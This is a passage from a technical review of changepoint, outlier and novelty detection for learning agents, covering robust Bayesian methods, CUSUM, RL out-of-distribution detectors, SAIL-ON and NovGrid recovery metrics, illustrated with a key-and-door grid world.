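Adams and MacKay's method has the same weakness as squared error. Suppose the agent expects the next episode to take 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 1, while an episode in a new run could take almost any number of steps, with a standard deviation of 100. If the next episode takes 30 steps, its probability is low under both runs but more than 10¹⁹ times higher under the new one. A hazard of 0.01 barely offsets that ratio, so a single odd episode makes the agent practically certain of a change.

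A common remedy is to use a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, which allows for occasional extreme values. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) takes this approach because an extreme point can otherwise count as evidence for two changepoints, one on either side of it. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, argue that heavy tails do little to protect the run length from outliers in online detection. Heavy tails make an outlier more probable under both the old run and a new one, so the ratio of the two probabilities, which determines the decision, barely changes.

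They instead change how much a probability counts. Where the standard method multiplies by the density f of the new observation, theirs multiplies by

exp{ f^β/β − (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f^(1+β) }

The β here is a robustness setting, unrelated to Fearnhead and Rigaill's penalty. As β approaches zero, the method becomes the standard one. With a positive β, an observation can count against the old run only up to a limit, because f^β can't fall below zero. In the example, with β at 0.2, the episode of 30 steps favours a new run by a factor of about 8 instead of 10¹⁹, and the probability of a change is only 0.07. If the next episode also takes 30 steps, the probability rises to about 0.8, and after a third it is above 0.99. The second and third episodes raise the probability this much because they agree with the first, as a new run would predict.

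Knoblauch and colleagues proved that, for a common type of regression model, suitable settings ensure that a single outlier can never make a change the more likely explanation. They apply a similar correction to the estimates within each run, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". On the uncleaned well data, the standard method's most likely run length dropped to zero 145 times, and more than 90% of these apparent changes were false. Even in its best overall segmentation, the standard method mistook eight outliers for changepoints, while the robust version mistook none. On nitrogen oxide readings from 29 stations in London, the robust version found a single change, at the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003, while more than 90% of the standard method's detections were false. Neither dataset has a list of true changepoints, so the researchers judged which detections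 were false from their own reading of the record.

The method is slow, because it needs a numerical approximation for every possible run at every step. Altamirano and colleagues devised a robust version with exact formulas, which ran about ten times faster. It fits the model by matching the slope of the log density instead of its height, and gives less weight to places where outliers would have a large effect. They compared it with the standard method on ten simulated series, each with 600 observations, six changepoints and 2% outliers:

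| | Robust version | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported changes that were real | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Share of real changes reported | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Average detection delay, in observations | 1.64 | 1.05 |

Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness caused no delay. Their averages suggest it did, but the standard method's delays varied too much for ten series to settle the question. They also calibrated one part of the weighting on the complete data set, which an agent can't do while data are still arriving, though they report that the results weren't very sensitive to this choice.

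They compared the standard method with the robust version on Dow Jones data from a day in April 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method reported three changepoints that day and the robust version reported none. Both detected the lasting fall in cryptocurrency prices when the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

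### What outliers cost even the best method

Some delay in detecting a change is unavoidable. Tang and colleagues worked out how much when each observation has a probability of up to ε of being an outlier. The outliers can take any value. The change comes after Δ observations, and the detector has to react to it as soon as possible while keeping its overall probability of a false alarm below α.

If the change is too small compared with ε, no method can detect it reliably, because outliers could produce the same shift in the data. For moderate changes, the delay falls as the change gets larger. For very large changes, it stops falling, and is roughly proportional to

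log(Δ/α) / log(1/ε)

The size of the change doesn't appear in this expression because a reading could be an outlier however far it is from what the agent expected. The agent therefore has to wait until there are too many such readings in a row to be a coincidence. The chance of k outliers in a row is at most ε^k, and the expression gives the value of k at which this bound falls to α/Δ.

The door behaves in much the same way. The expression gives a wait 2.4 times as long when ε is 20% as when it is 2%. The two locks in the table needed five failures and two, a ratio of 2.5. The formula gives only the order of magnitude, so the close match is partly luck, but the match shows that the agent's longer wait at the unreliable lock isn't a defect of that particular calculation.

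### Jams that come in runs

Tang and colleagues assume that outliers occur independently, as in the simple door formula. Chen and Wu (2025) drop this assumption in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*. They define a collective anomaly as a run of unusual observations that ends with a return to the previous state. Their example is travel demand, where a traffic accident causes an anomaly and new infrastructure causes a changepoint.

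An earlier method, in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021), adds isolated anomalies to Adams and MacKay's model and, according to Chen and Wu, treats them as draws from a fixed normal distribution. Chen and Wu's own model also allows for runs of anomalies. It treats a departure as an anomaly if the data return to their earlier distribution within a set number of steps, and as a changepoint if they don't. The algorithm keeps joint probabilities for the most recent anomaly and the most recent changepoint, and it can remove an anomaly from the record after identifying it. Chen and Wu report that their method raised far fewer false alarms in simulations than several others.

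The user has to choose the maximum length of an anomaly. For the gritty lock, a limit of five attempts would be too short, since about a third of its jams last longer. A limit of 21 would cover 99% of them, but the agent might then try a useless key 21 times after a real change. Fearnhead and Rigaill's minimum segment length involves the same compromise.

Detailed records help distinguish an outlier from a change. Chen and Wu show a series with a six-step anomaly and a later changepoint, then average it over blocks of five and ten observations. The averaging makes the anomaly fade and the abrupt change look gradual. Similarly, an agent that records only its total reward per episode loses much of the information that could distinguish a jam from a new lock.

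*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) presents a method for data with both abrupt and gradual changes in one chapter and an update rule that resists outliers in the next. Keeping the methods separate suggests that work on handling changes and outliers together is still recent.

### How people respond to changepoints and oddballs

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested whether people treat the two kinds of surprise differently. They asked 39 people, mostly young adults, to play a video game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball per trial. Players placed a shield on the circle to block the ball, and had to infer the cannon's aim from where earlier balls had landed.

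In the changepoint condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed except that, with probability 0.14 on each trial, it turned to a random new direction. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slowly, and with probability 0.14 a ball landed at a random place unrelated to the aim. Each player completed 240 trials per condition. The learning rate was the distance the player moved the shield divided by the size of the last error, so a player who missed by 100 degrees and then moved the shield by 30 had a learning rate of 0.3.

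An ideal player would have a high learning rate after a surprising shot in the changepoint condition, because the earlier shots no longer matter, and a low one in the oddball condition. The players followed this pattern. Surprise had no consistent effect on learning across both conditions combined (coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.03), but the difference in its effect between the conditions was large (0.71, standard error 0.07).

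The researchers also recorded the players' brain activity with scalp electrodes, focusing on the P300, a rise in voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after an event. The P300 was larger after both changepoints and oddballs, but a larger P300 predicted more learning in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition. No signal tracked learning in the same way in both conditions. Nassar and colleagues conclude that the P300 reflects surprise, and that later processing interprets it according to context. They note that an earlier brain-imaging study by d'Acremont and Bossaerts, which also compared the two contexts, found no region whose activity purely reflected updating. These results are correlational, so they don't show that the P300 changes how much people learn.

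The players had an important advantage over the agent at the door because, before each condition, the researchers explained how the cannon worked and let them practise with it in view. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply the right response when they know which kind of surprise to expect, but not that they can work this out from the data or cope when jams and changes occur in the same session. The conditions also differed in that the aim drifted in only one of them.

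### Two meanings of "novelty detection"

In much of machine learning, "novelty detection" means flagging inputs that look unlike the training data. Such a detector scores one input at a time for how unusual it is. In research on sudden change, the term means deciding that the environment now works differently.

A detector of unusual inputs should flag a single jam, because a failed attempt is rare, but for a detector of sudden changes the same flag would be a false alarm. In the cannon game, the early part of the P300, which researchers also call the "novelty P300", responded to changepoints and oddballs alike, so it was a detector of unusual inputs and not specifically of changes.

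The first kind of detector can also miss a sudden change. The key swap doesn't alter how the grid looks, so a detector that examines pictures one at a time would flag nothing while the agent kept failing at the door. A paper that reports good "novelty detection" may therefore have tested either ability, and a reader has to check whether the test included isolated anomalies that the system was supposed to ignore.

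### Scoring outlier rejection

One way to score outlier rejection is to generate data from a known process, replace a fraction of them with outliers, and measure how far the estimates move from the truth as the outliers become more frequent or more extreme. The influence function, a standard tool for this, gives the effect on an estimate of contaminating the data with a tiny amount of a chosen value. As that value moves away from the rest of the data, the effect grows without limit for the average but levels off for the Huber estimate. Altamirano and colleagues prove that the corresponding measure for their method has an upper bound.

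The choice of error measure can change which loss function ranks best. Fearnhead and Rigaill ran six simulated scenarios with varying amounts of extreme noise. By squared error in the estimated average, the biweight loss was usually best when extreme values were common. By the Rand index, which measures how well the estimated segments overlap with the true ones, the Huber loss did best overall. Squared error is the better measure for a tester who cares about what the agent expects next, and the Rand index is better for one who cares about when the change happened.

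The other way is to count needless updates after isolated anomalies. For a detector, these are the changes it reports when none has occurred. The comparison by Altamirano and colleagues uses the share of reported changes that are real, which is harder to interpret because it depends on how many real changes the data contain. In a series with no changes, a single false alarm makes that share zero. The number of false alarms per isolated anomaly can be compared more fairly across tests.

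Many agents have no separate detector, so the tester has to look at their behaviour. In the grid, the tester can make the yellow key fail once, restore it, and count how many of the next episodes the agent spends fetching the blue key or wandering. A second group of runs without the jam shows how often the agent does this anyway. If the agent learns by adjusting a network, the tester can also compare its probability of choosing the yellow key before and after the jam, which reveals small needless updates that haven't yet changed its behaviour. The learning rate after oddballs in the cannon game is a similar measure.

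An agent that never learns gets a perfect score for needless updates, because it keeps using the yellow key after every jam. A test of outlier rejection therefore has to mix one-off failures with lasting ones, and report both the number of needless updates and how long the agent takes to adapt to the lasting failures.

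## Detecting a change from the agent's own experience

An agent's actions determine what it observes, whereas a probe in a well records the rock regardless of what the driller believes. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give this as one reason detectors built for images or passive records don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

### How the agent's behaviour shapes the evidence

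No detector can find a change in a place the agent never visits. Suppose the grid has several locked doors, and the agent passes the altered one in only one episode out of 20. A detector that needs six attempts at that door will take about 120 episodes to react, nearly all of them spent waiting for the agent to reach it. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures delay from the first step at which the agent could have observed the change. A detector can have a delay of zero on this measure even if the agent had already spent thousands of steps in the altered environment before that point.

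Successive observations also depend on each other. An agent standing at the door will still be near it on the next step, so odd views tend to come in runs, and ten of them are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Observations also change over the course of a normal episode. Mittag and colleagues used a simulated lunar lander, whose observations near the ground differ from those high up on every flight. One of their detectors seemed to perform well because its scores differed between early and late steps, but the scores differed in the same way on undisturbed flights. When the researchers compared each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed flight, the detector's AUROC was only 0.54. AUROC is the probability that a disturbed observation gets a higher score than an undisturbed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

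The agent's own learning shifts the data as well. As its policy improves, it stops going to places it visited early in training, and a model trained alongside the policy learns little about them. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe an agent that always walked from the left of a grid, through a door, to a goal on the right, with no reason to look back at the door. When they started it on the right instead, the detector flagged the back of the door as new. In a related test, they disabled the goal and checked whether the detector picked out the steps that involved it. Its accuracy was 49%, but rose to 91% when they had trained the agent from both sides of the map. That remedy worked because they knew which unexplored area would matter, which a designer facing an unforeseen change wouldn't know.

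*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) separates the two situations that this detector confused. In the first, the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training. In the second, the transition function differs from the one the agent trained under, and only this counts as a sudden change. Exploring more before deployment reduces the confusion but requires extra training.

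### Four signals an agent can monitor

The most obvious signal is falling reward. An agent can use it without a model of the environment, and it measures what the designer cares about. But the drop can come late. In the grid, the only reward is at the goal, so an agent whose yellow key has stopped working may wander for the rest of the episode before its reward shows that anything is wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues reject reward as a signal partly for this reason and partly because, in a dangerous setting, the agent may not be able to recover from the loss that reveals the change. A low reward also doesn't identify what has changed.

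A detector that monitors reward will also miss a change that opens a shortcut if the agent keeps to its old routine. Suppose fetching the key and walking to the goal takes 20 steps, while walking straight through a door that no longer needs a key would take 12. An agent that still fetches the key collects the same reward as before, so making the detector more sensitive can't help. The agent has to try the door without the key, and if it does so once in 200 episodes, it will take 200 episodes on average to get its first evidence of the change.

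Another signal is transition-prediction error, the gap between the next state a model predicts and the one the agent observes. After the key swap, this error appears on the first failed attempt, well before the reward is due. It can also reveal a shortcut if the agent tries the door empty-handed or if the door looks different. However, the error may only mean that the model is poor in places the agent seldom visited, such as the back of the door.

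Agents that plan with explicit rules can watch for actions that fail even though their preconditions are met. If an agent has a rule that a door opens when it is holding the yellow key, and the door stays shut, it knows which rule to suspect. WorldCloner detects changes by comparing events with rules it has learned. An agent that types commands into a terminal can use error messages in a similar way. But the door would stay shut whether its lock was jammed or replaced, so the agent still needs some way to weigh repeated failures. To detect shortcuts, it must also watch for actions that succeed when its rules predict failure.

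The agent can also look for unusual inputs. In *Cognitive Agentic AI*, Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues built a social robot that turns camera images into keywords and compares them with keywords from tasks it knows. They report 89% accuracy in detecting unfamiliar tasks. This approach suits new activities and objects, but it would miss the key swap, which doesn't change the image.

| Signal | The blue key replaces the yellow | The door stops needing a key but looks the same | Common cause of false alarms |
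|---|---|---|---|
| Falling reward | Responds, but late | No response | Bad luck or harder episodes |
| Prediction error | Responds at the first failed attempt | Responds only if the agent tries the door without a key | Places the model knows poorly |
| Failed precondition | Responds at the first failed attempt and identifies the rule | No response, because nothing fails | One-off failures such as jams |
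| Unusual inputs | Little or no response | No response | Harmless changes in appearance |

A signal helps only if the agent monitors it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* describes a simulated mission in which the range of enemy missiles suddenly increases. The agent controlling the aircraft doesn't notice the change and keeps sending more aircraft to be shot down.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

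One failed attempt proves little, so a detector has to accumulate evidence. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this with a single running number. Unlike the Bayesian methods, it doesn't need to know how often changes happen. It needs p₀(x), the probability of an observation x before the change, and p₁(x), its probability afterwards. After each observation, the detector updates its sum S:

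S ← max(0, S + log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The logarithm of the ratio is positive when the observation is more likely after a change than before one, and negative when it is less likely.

Suppose the yellow key normally fails on 10% of attempts, and after a change to the lock it fails on 60%. A failure is six times as likely after the change, so each failure adds log 6, or 1.79. The chance of a success drops from 0.9 to 0.4, so each success subtracts 0.81. With a threshold of 4, two failures in a row bring the sum to 3.58 and a third raises the alarm. Three failures still raise the alarm if a success follows the first one, since the sum goes to 1.79, 0.98, 2.77 and then 4.56.

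The reset at zero keeps past successes from delaying the detection of a change. Without it, 100 successes would bring the sum down to −81, and the agent would then need 48 failures in a row to reach the threshold instead of three. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, in which the detector raises the alarm as soon as the total evidence from any stretch of data ending at the present reaches the threshold. The reset therefore amounts to choosing the starting point that makes a change look most likely.

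The average detection delay and the average run length to false alarm measure how well such a detector performs. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the latter as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change ever occurs.

After the lock changes, each attempt adds an average of 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75 to the sum. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how easily they can be distinguished from data. Dividing the threshold, h = 4, by 0.75 gives a mean delay of roughly 5 attempts. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h on the mean time to a false alarm, which is about 55 attempts here.

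These figures are a rule of thumb and a lower limit. Since the lock has only two outcomes, we can calculate the true values by working through the values the sum can take. When the sum starts at zero, the mean delay is 5.9 attempts and the mean time to a false alarm is about 360 attempts. A designer who used the lower limit of 55 as the estimate would expect false alarms more than six times as often as they occur, and might set the threshold too high.

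| Threshold | Fewest failures in a row that raise an alarm | Approximate mean delay, in attempts | Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm, in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.3 | 55 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.0 | 403 |
| 8 | 5 | 10.7 | 2,981 |

Raising the threshold by 2 adds fewer than three extra attempts and multiplies the guaranteed time by more than seven. This is worthwhile at the door, where an extra attempt takes one step, but not if every failed attempt damages a robot's arm.

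Every other detector faces the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in text from language models, explains why. If false alarms must be at least γ observations apart on average, the detector needs about log γ units of evidence before it stops. Each observation after the change supplies, on average, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, so the shortest possible delay is about log γ divided by that divergence. CUSUM achieves the best possible worst-case delay when the observations are independent and the designer knows both distributions.

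*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* also points out that this γ is measured in single observations. A guarantee of 55 attempts is ample for a door that the agent tries once per episode, but a detector that checks every step of a 200-step episode could still raise several false alarms per episode under the same guarantee.

The designer rarely knows how a changed lock will behave. If the new failure rate is 100%, the detector above still works, raising the alarm after three attempts. If the rate rises from 10% to only 30%, each attempt lowers the sum by 0.03 on average, so the alarm goes off only after an unlucky run of failures. If the lock becomes more reliable, the sum stays near zero. Detecting an improvement requires a second CUSUM that tests for a fall in the failure rate.

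Correlated observations weaken the guarantee further. If grit makes jams repeat, three failures in a row are common even with the old lock, and the e^h bound on false alarms no longer holds. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022) shows that, for a test designed for such dependent data, the mean time to a false alarm still grows exponentially with the threshold. But the growth rate depends on the process, so a designer has to estimate it from runs without a change.

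### Detectors for reinforcement learning agents

Researchers mostly study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an agent's situation differs from those it trained in. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, AAMAS 2024) divides these differences into sensory anomalies, which alter only what the agent observes, and semantic anomalies, which alter how the environment works. A smudge on a camera lens is a sensory anomaly, and the key swap is a semantic one.

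They argued that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly added noise that was independent from one step to the next, whereas a fault such as a smudged lens repeats the same error. They therefore trained agents with independent noise and then, at a random moment, made each noise value depend on an earlier one without making the noise any larger. PEDM, a leading detector that predicts the next state with an ensemble of neural networks, barely detected the change, because each step still looked plausible and only the pattern over several steps had changed. Its average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.51 on pure noise, 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself.

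The paper's own detector, DEXTER, computes a large set of statistics over the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then scores how easily random splits of the data separate those statistics from the training examples. DEXTER+C feeds the scores into a CUSUM with a threshold set to give false alarms in about 1% of normal episodes. On the pure noise, DEXTER+C took 20 to 28 steps to detect the change, while PEDM with a CUSUM never detected it within the 200-step episodes.

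On standard tests with large, abrupt changes, the ranking reversed. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely altered the physics of a cart balancing a pole, PEDM with a CUSUM reacted within three steps, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. They suggest combining the two detectors. An agent that fetches keys would need the fast one for a changed lock and the slow one for a sensor that has started to err in a regular pattern.

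Zollicoffer and colleagues looked for a way to avoid setting a threshold by hand, since choosing a good one requires some idea of the change to come. Their detector uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to actions. The model summarises each scene, and the detector compares its summary based on both the history and the current image with three others:

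- D₁ is the distance to the summary it predicted from the history alone, before it saw the image;
- D₂ is the distance to the summary it would predict with no history and no image;
- D₃ is the distance to the summary it would form from the image with no history.

The detector reports a change when D₁ is greater than D₂ − D₃. In a familiar environment, the history makes the prediction accurate, so D₁ is small. After a change, the history becomes misleading, so D₁ grows, while D₂ − D₃ tends to shrink.

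In tests on a 6×6 grid with a key and a door, using changes from NovGrid, the detector raised false alarms at a rate of 1% or less when the grid was unchanged, compared with 52% for RIQN, an earlier detector that relies on CUSUM. When the door disappeared, which is a shortcut change, the detector flagged it an average of 0.12 steps after it became observable. Prediction error reveals this change because the missing door is visible. The results were much weaker for changes that the camera can't show directly. When the joint damping of a simulated four-legged robot changed, the AUROC was 0.51 and the delay was about 90 to 113 steps.

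Changes that depend on the agent's action are especially hard to detect. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance to the lunar lander, using a fixed policy. The best AUROC was 0.999 for added sensor noise, 0.927 when every movement of the craft was larger than it should have been, and 0.636 when that same distortion applied only while the main engine was firing. The key swap is even narrower, since it affects one action in one place with one of two objects in hand.

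CUSUM came last in that comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.495. The version tested adds up deviations from a reference average instead of likelihood ratios. A lander's height and speed depart from their averages on every normal flight, which may be why the sum couldn't separate normal flights from disturbed ones. DEXTER+C also adds up deviations, but of a score that already summarises a pattern over time. How well CUSUM works therefore depends heavily on what it adds up. These figures come from one environment, one trained policy and 20 disturbed flights per disturbance, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

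Complicated detectors don't always do better. The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. Its reported accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher than that of strong alternatives, with about 600 times less computation. An average over an episode suits disturbances that affect every step, but it would probably dilute the signal from a single failed attempt to open a door.

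### How SAIL-ON scored detection

These studies mostly score detectors on each step, whereas DARPA's SAIL-ON programme scored whole trials. In each trial, the agent went through a long series of episodes that were normal at first, until a hidden change occurred and persisted to the end. Nobody told the agent whether or when a change would come, and the developers didn't know what kinds of change the evaluators had prepared.

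Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (2025), set out the programme's detection measures:

- the share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports a change after it has occurred and not before;
- the share of trials with a false alarm before the change;
- the delay in episodes, averaged over the correctly detected trials only.

A tester has to read these measures together. An agent that never reports a change raises no false alarms, and one that reports a change in the first episode never misses one, but neither gets credit for a correct detection. The delay is the easiest measure to misread, because it leaves out every trial in which the agent failed. The false-alarm figure also depends on how long the normal part lasts, since a detector that usually raises no false alarm in 40 episodes might raise one in 400.

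The programme scored the agent's reaction separately, by dividing the agent's performance after the change by a standard agent's performance before the change. A ratio above 1 can mean that the agent adapted well, but it can also mean that the change made the task easier or that the agent was better than the standard agent from the start.

### Winning at Monopoly without reporting the change

An early evaluation showed that an agent's ability to detect a change and its performance can differ widely. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) built a Monopoly agent, which an independent team tested. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators introduced one change in one of the games and kept it for the rest.

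The agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position from quantities such as rents and the probabilities of dice rolls. It can read some of these from the board but has to infer others from the results of its actions, so it may not learn of a new sale price until it sells a property.

| Type of change | Trials detected correctly | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 76% |
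| Medium: attributes such as rents or mortgage rates | 90% | 94% |
| Hard: attributes such as rents or mortgage rates | 75% | 62% |
| Hard: positions of properties and colour sets | 32% | 82% |
| Hard: new classes of objects or actions | 48% | 29% |

The agent correctly detected only 32% of hard changes to the positions and colour sets of properties, but it won about 82% of its games after those changes, more than in the ordinary game. It detected new classes of objects or actions in 48% of trials, but won only 29% of those games. A competing agent detected half as many of the new classes and won 43% of its games.

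The 82% doesn't establish that the agent adapted without detecting the change. In some trials, the agent may have failed the detection test because of an early false alarm but still registered the real change later. The changes may also have made the game easier for this agent. To find out, the evaluators would have needed to run, on the same changed boards, a copy of the agent that never updated its estimates. A simpler explanation also fits the design. If the agent reads the current layout from the board before every move, it has the right information even if it never compares that layout with the old one.

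### A test in smart homes

Holder and colleagues applied the SAIL-ON protocol outside games. Their system uses data from motion, door, light and temperature sensors to identify which of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping, a resident is doing. Each episode is one day, and each trial lasts 200 days, with a change at a random point between days 30 and 50. The researchers ran 90 trials for each of eight types of change. The data came from four real homes, extended with synthetic days modelled on the real ones.

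Holder and colleagues' detector, OTACON, learns a probability model of the normal data and calculates how surprising each new record is. A changepoint detector then looks for a lasting shift in surprise. They compared OTACON with one method that monitors the classifier's errors, which is like monitoring reward, and another that checks each input feature for a shift. The table gives the share of trials with a correct detection, the share with false alarms and the average delay.

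| Change | OTACON | Monitoring errors | Monitoring input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 17%, 0%, 103 days | 19%, 80%, 48 days | 22%, 78%, 9 days |
| Another resident's data appear | 90%, 2%, 6.5 days | 4%, 96%, 3.5 days | 89%, 11%, 6.7 days |
| Visitors arrive | 91%, 9%, 0.9 days | 2%, 98%, 0 days | 87%, 14%, 16 days |
| Cold makes motion sensors misfire | 57%, 11%, 37 days | 7%, 92%, 19 days | 90%, 9%, 30 days |

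Delay can be misleading, as the row for visitors shows. Monitoring the classifier's errors detected the change with a delay of zero days, but in only 2% of trials. In nearly all the others, it had already raised a false alarm because the classifier's accuracy varied so much from day to day. The researchers had already adjusted the method's settings to make it less sensitive. OTACON was the most reliable overall, though monitoring the input features did better on misfiring sensors.

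The extra sensors resemble a shortcut. The old classifier had never relied on them, so it worked as well as before, and OTACON detected the change in only 17% of trials. Holder and colleagues designed OTACON to retrain only if performance fell, so it would not have used the new information even after detecting the change. They call changes that don't reduce performance nuisance novelties. Under Balloch's definition, the extra sensors would be a nuisance only if they couldn't improve the best solution.

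Agents differ from other detectors because their actions affect what they observe, and this test leaves out that difficulty. The system's predictions don't affect the home, so it can't miss a change by avoiding a room, and it can't run an experiment to check whether something has changed.

### Whether an agent has to detect a change before it can adapt

Zollicoffer and colleagues write that detection has to come before halting the agent or adapting its policy. This is plainly true of halting, but the smart-home study contains a counterexample for adaptation. Holder and colleagues also ran a version of the classifier that had no detector and retrained every day on its most recent 100,000 examples, and it recovered quickly. OTACON roughly matched it on four of the eight types of change, did worse on three and did better on one. The NovGrid baseline also recovered from the key swap, though not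 fully, just by continuing to learn.

The comparison in the smart homes was uneven because the classifier that retrained daily received correct labels from the start, while OTACON received them only after it reported a change. Under those rules, detection was valuable because it gave OTACON access to the labels. Many real systems have similar limits. Labels cost money, and an agent that explores all the time wastes steps on days when nothing has changed. Detection lets the agent save labeling and exploration for when they are likely to be useful.

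An agent that learns constantly also needs experience that reveals the change. If it never tries the unlocked door without a key, further training on its own data will only reinforce the old routine. Occasionally testing old assumptions on purpose would help both kinds of agent, because the attempt that reveals the change is also the first example of the better route.

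## Recovering performance after a change

After an agent learns that the yellow key no longer works, it still has to discover the blue key and change its routine. One agent may do this quickly but settle for an inefficient route, while another may fail for a long time and then recover completely. A single score can't capture both how quickly and how fully an agent recovers.

### Measures of recovery

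Balloch and colleagues built four measures into NovGrid:

- resilience: how well the trained agent copes with the change if it does no further learning;
- one-shot adaptive performance: how well it does after learning from a single episode in the changed environment;
- adaptive efficiency: how many steps it needs to level off again;
- asymptotic adaptive performance: the level it finally reaches.

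Balloch keeps these names in his thesis but calculates resilience differently. In the NovGrid paper, resilience is the trained agent's score after the change minus a random agent's score in the same environment, so higher is better. In the thesis, it is the trained agent's best score before the change minus its score afterwards, so higher is worse. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 at best before the change and 0.05 after it, while a random agent scores 0. Its resilience is 0.05 by the paper's definition and 0.90 by the thesis's. Both figures describe an almost total failure, but anyone who read the thesis's figure using the paper's definition would think the change had barely affected the agent.

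Adaptive efficiency can also mislead. In the thesis, it is the number of steps an agent takes to reach 95% of its own maximum performance in the changed environment. An agent that peaks at 0.40 has to reach only 0.38, while one that peaks at 0.97 has to reach 0.92. The weaker agent may well reach its threshold first, so the measure means little unless asymptotic performance is reported too.

The thesis adds a fifth measure, the transfer area under the curve:

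Tr-AUC = ½ × (max r_S + (1/K) × Σ r_{i,T})

Here max r_S is the agent's final performance in the source (original) environment. Each r_{i,T} is a reward in the target (changed) environment, and the sum runs over the K measurements taken until the agent reaches its final performance there. An agent that scored 0.97 before the change and averaged 0.61 while recovering gets 0.79. Balloch designed the measure to penalise agents that look good after a change only because they were poor before it, or the reverse.

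Half of this score comes from performance before the change, so an agent that scores 0.97 before the swap and 0 afterward still gets 0.485. The score can also hide how quickly an agent recovers. If an agent's reward climbs in a straight line from 0 to 0.97, it averages 0.485 over the climb whether that takes one million steps or three million. A tester who wants the score to reflect speed should average over the same number of steps for every agent.

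### The 2022 baseline in these terms

The PPO agent in the NovGrid paper had a resilience of 0.053 after the key swap. This equals the trained agent's score with learning turned off, because the random agent never earned any reward on that grid. The PPO agent's one-shot performance, measured after one episode of learning, was 0.22. Its adaptive efficiency was the roughly 300,000 steps it took to level off, and its asymptotic performance was the reward of about 0.8 at which it settled.

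Balloch and colleagues considered the one-shot figure a promising sign. It is hard to interpret because an episode in this grid earns nothing if the agent fails, so a figure taken after one episode in one demonstration depends heavily on luck. Testers who use this measure need to repeat the change many times and average the results.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | What the agent does once the yellow key fails | What it depends on |
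|---|---|---|
| Keep training | Acts and learns as before until it happens on the blue key | Plenty of time and some randomness in its actions |
| Explore more | Seeks out unfamiliar actions and places, then learns from what works | Room to experiment safely |
| Repair a model | Corrects its rule about keys, then replans or practises with the new rules | A model with parts that it can change separately |
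| Infer the hidden condition | Takes the failure as a sign that the other key now works, and fetches it | Earlier training on many kinds of lock |
| Restart | Discards what it knows and learns the changed grid from nothing | Cheap experience |

The NovGrid baseline kept training, which is slow because the only reward is at the goal and a trained agent nearly always repeats the actions that used to lead there. To get any reward after the swap, the agent has to pick up the blue key by chance, take it to the door, open the door and reach the goal, all in one episode. Until then every episode ends with zero reward, which discourages the old actions without showing which new ones would work.

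### Adding exploration

More exploration should shorten this search. Balloch tested this by comparing plain PPO with ten versions that each added a different exploration method. The agents trained in one environment until most had stopped improving, and then the environment changed without warning. The experiment covered four changes in grid worlds, with ten runs per method, and one change in a simulated walking robot, with five runs per method. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) describes an earlier version of the experiment.

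Three of the methods illustrate the main differences:

- NoisyNets adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network, which makes its behaviour less predictable.
- RE3 pays the agent a bonus for visiting varied states. It judges variety by passing each observation through a fixed random network and measuring how far the result is from its nearest neighbours.
- DIAYN gives the agent a randomly chosen "skill" for each episode, along with a bonus if another network can tell from the agent's states which skill it is using. This encourages different skills to lead to different places.

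The table shows the average adaptive efficiency in millions of steps. The number in brackets is the share of runs that recovered, and the averages include only those runs.

| Change | Plain PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key replaces the yellow (DoorKeyChange) | 1.50 (100%) | 0.97 (89%) | 1.21 (100%) | 1.52 (100%) |
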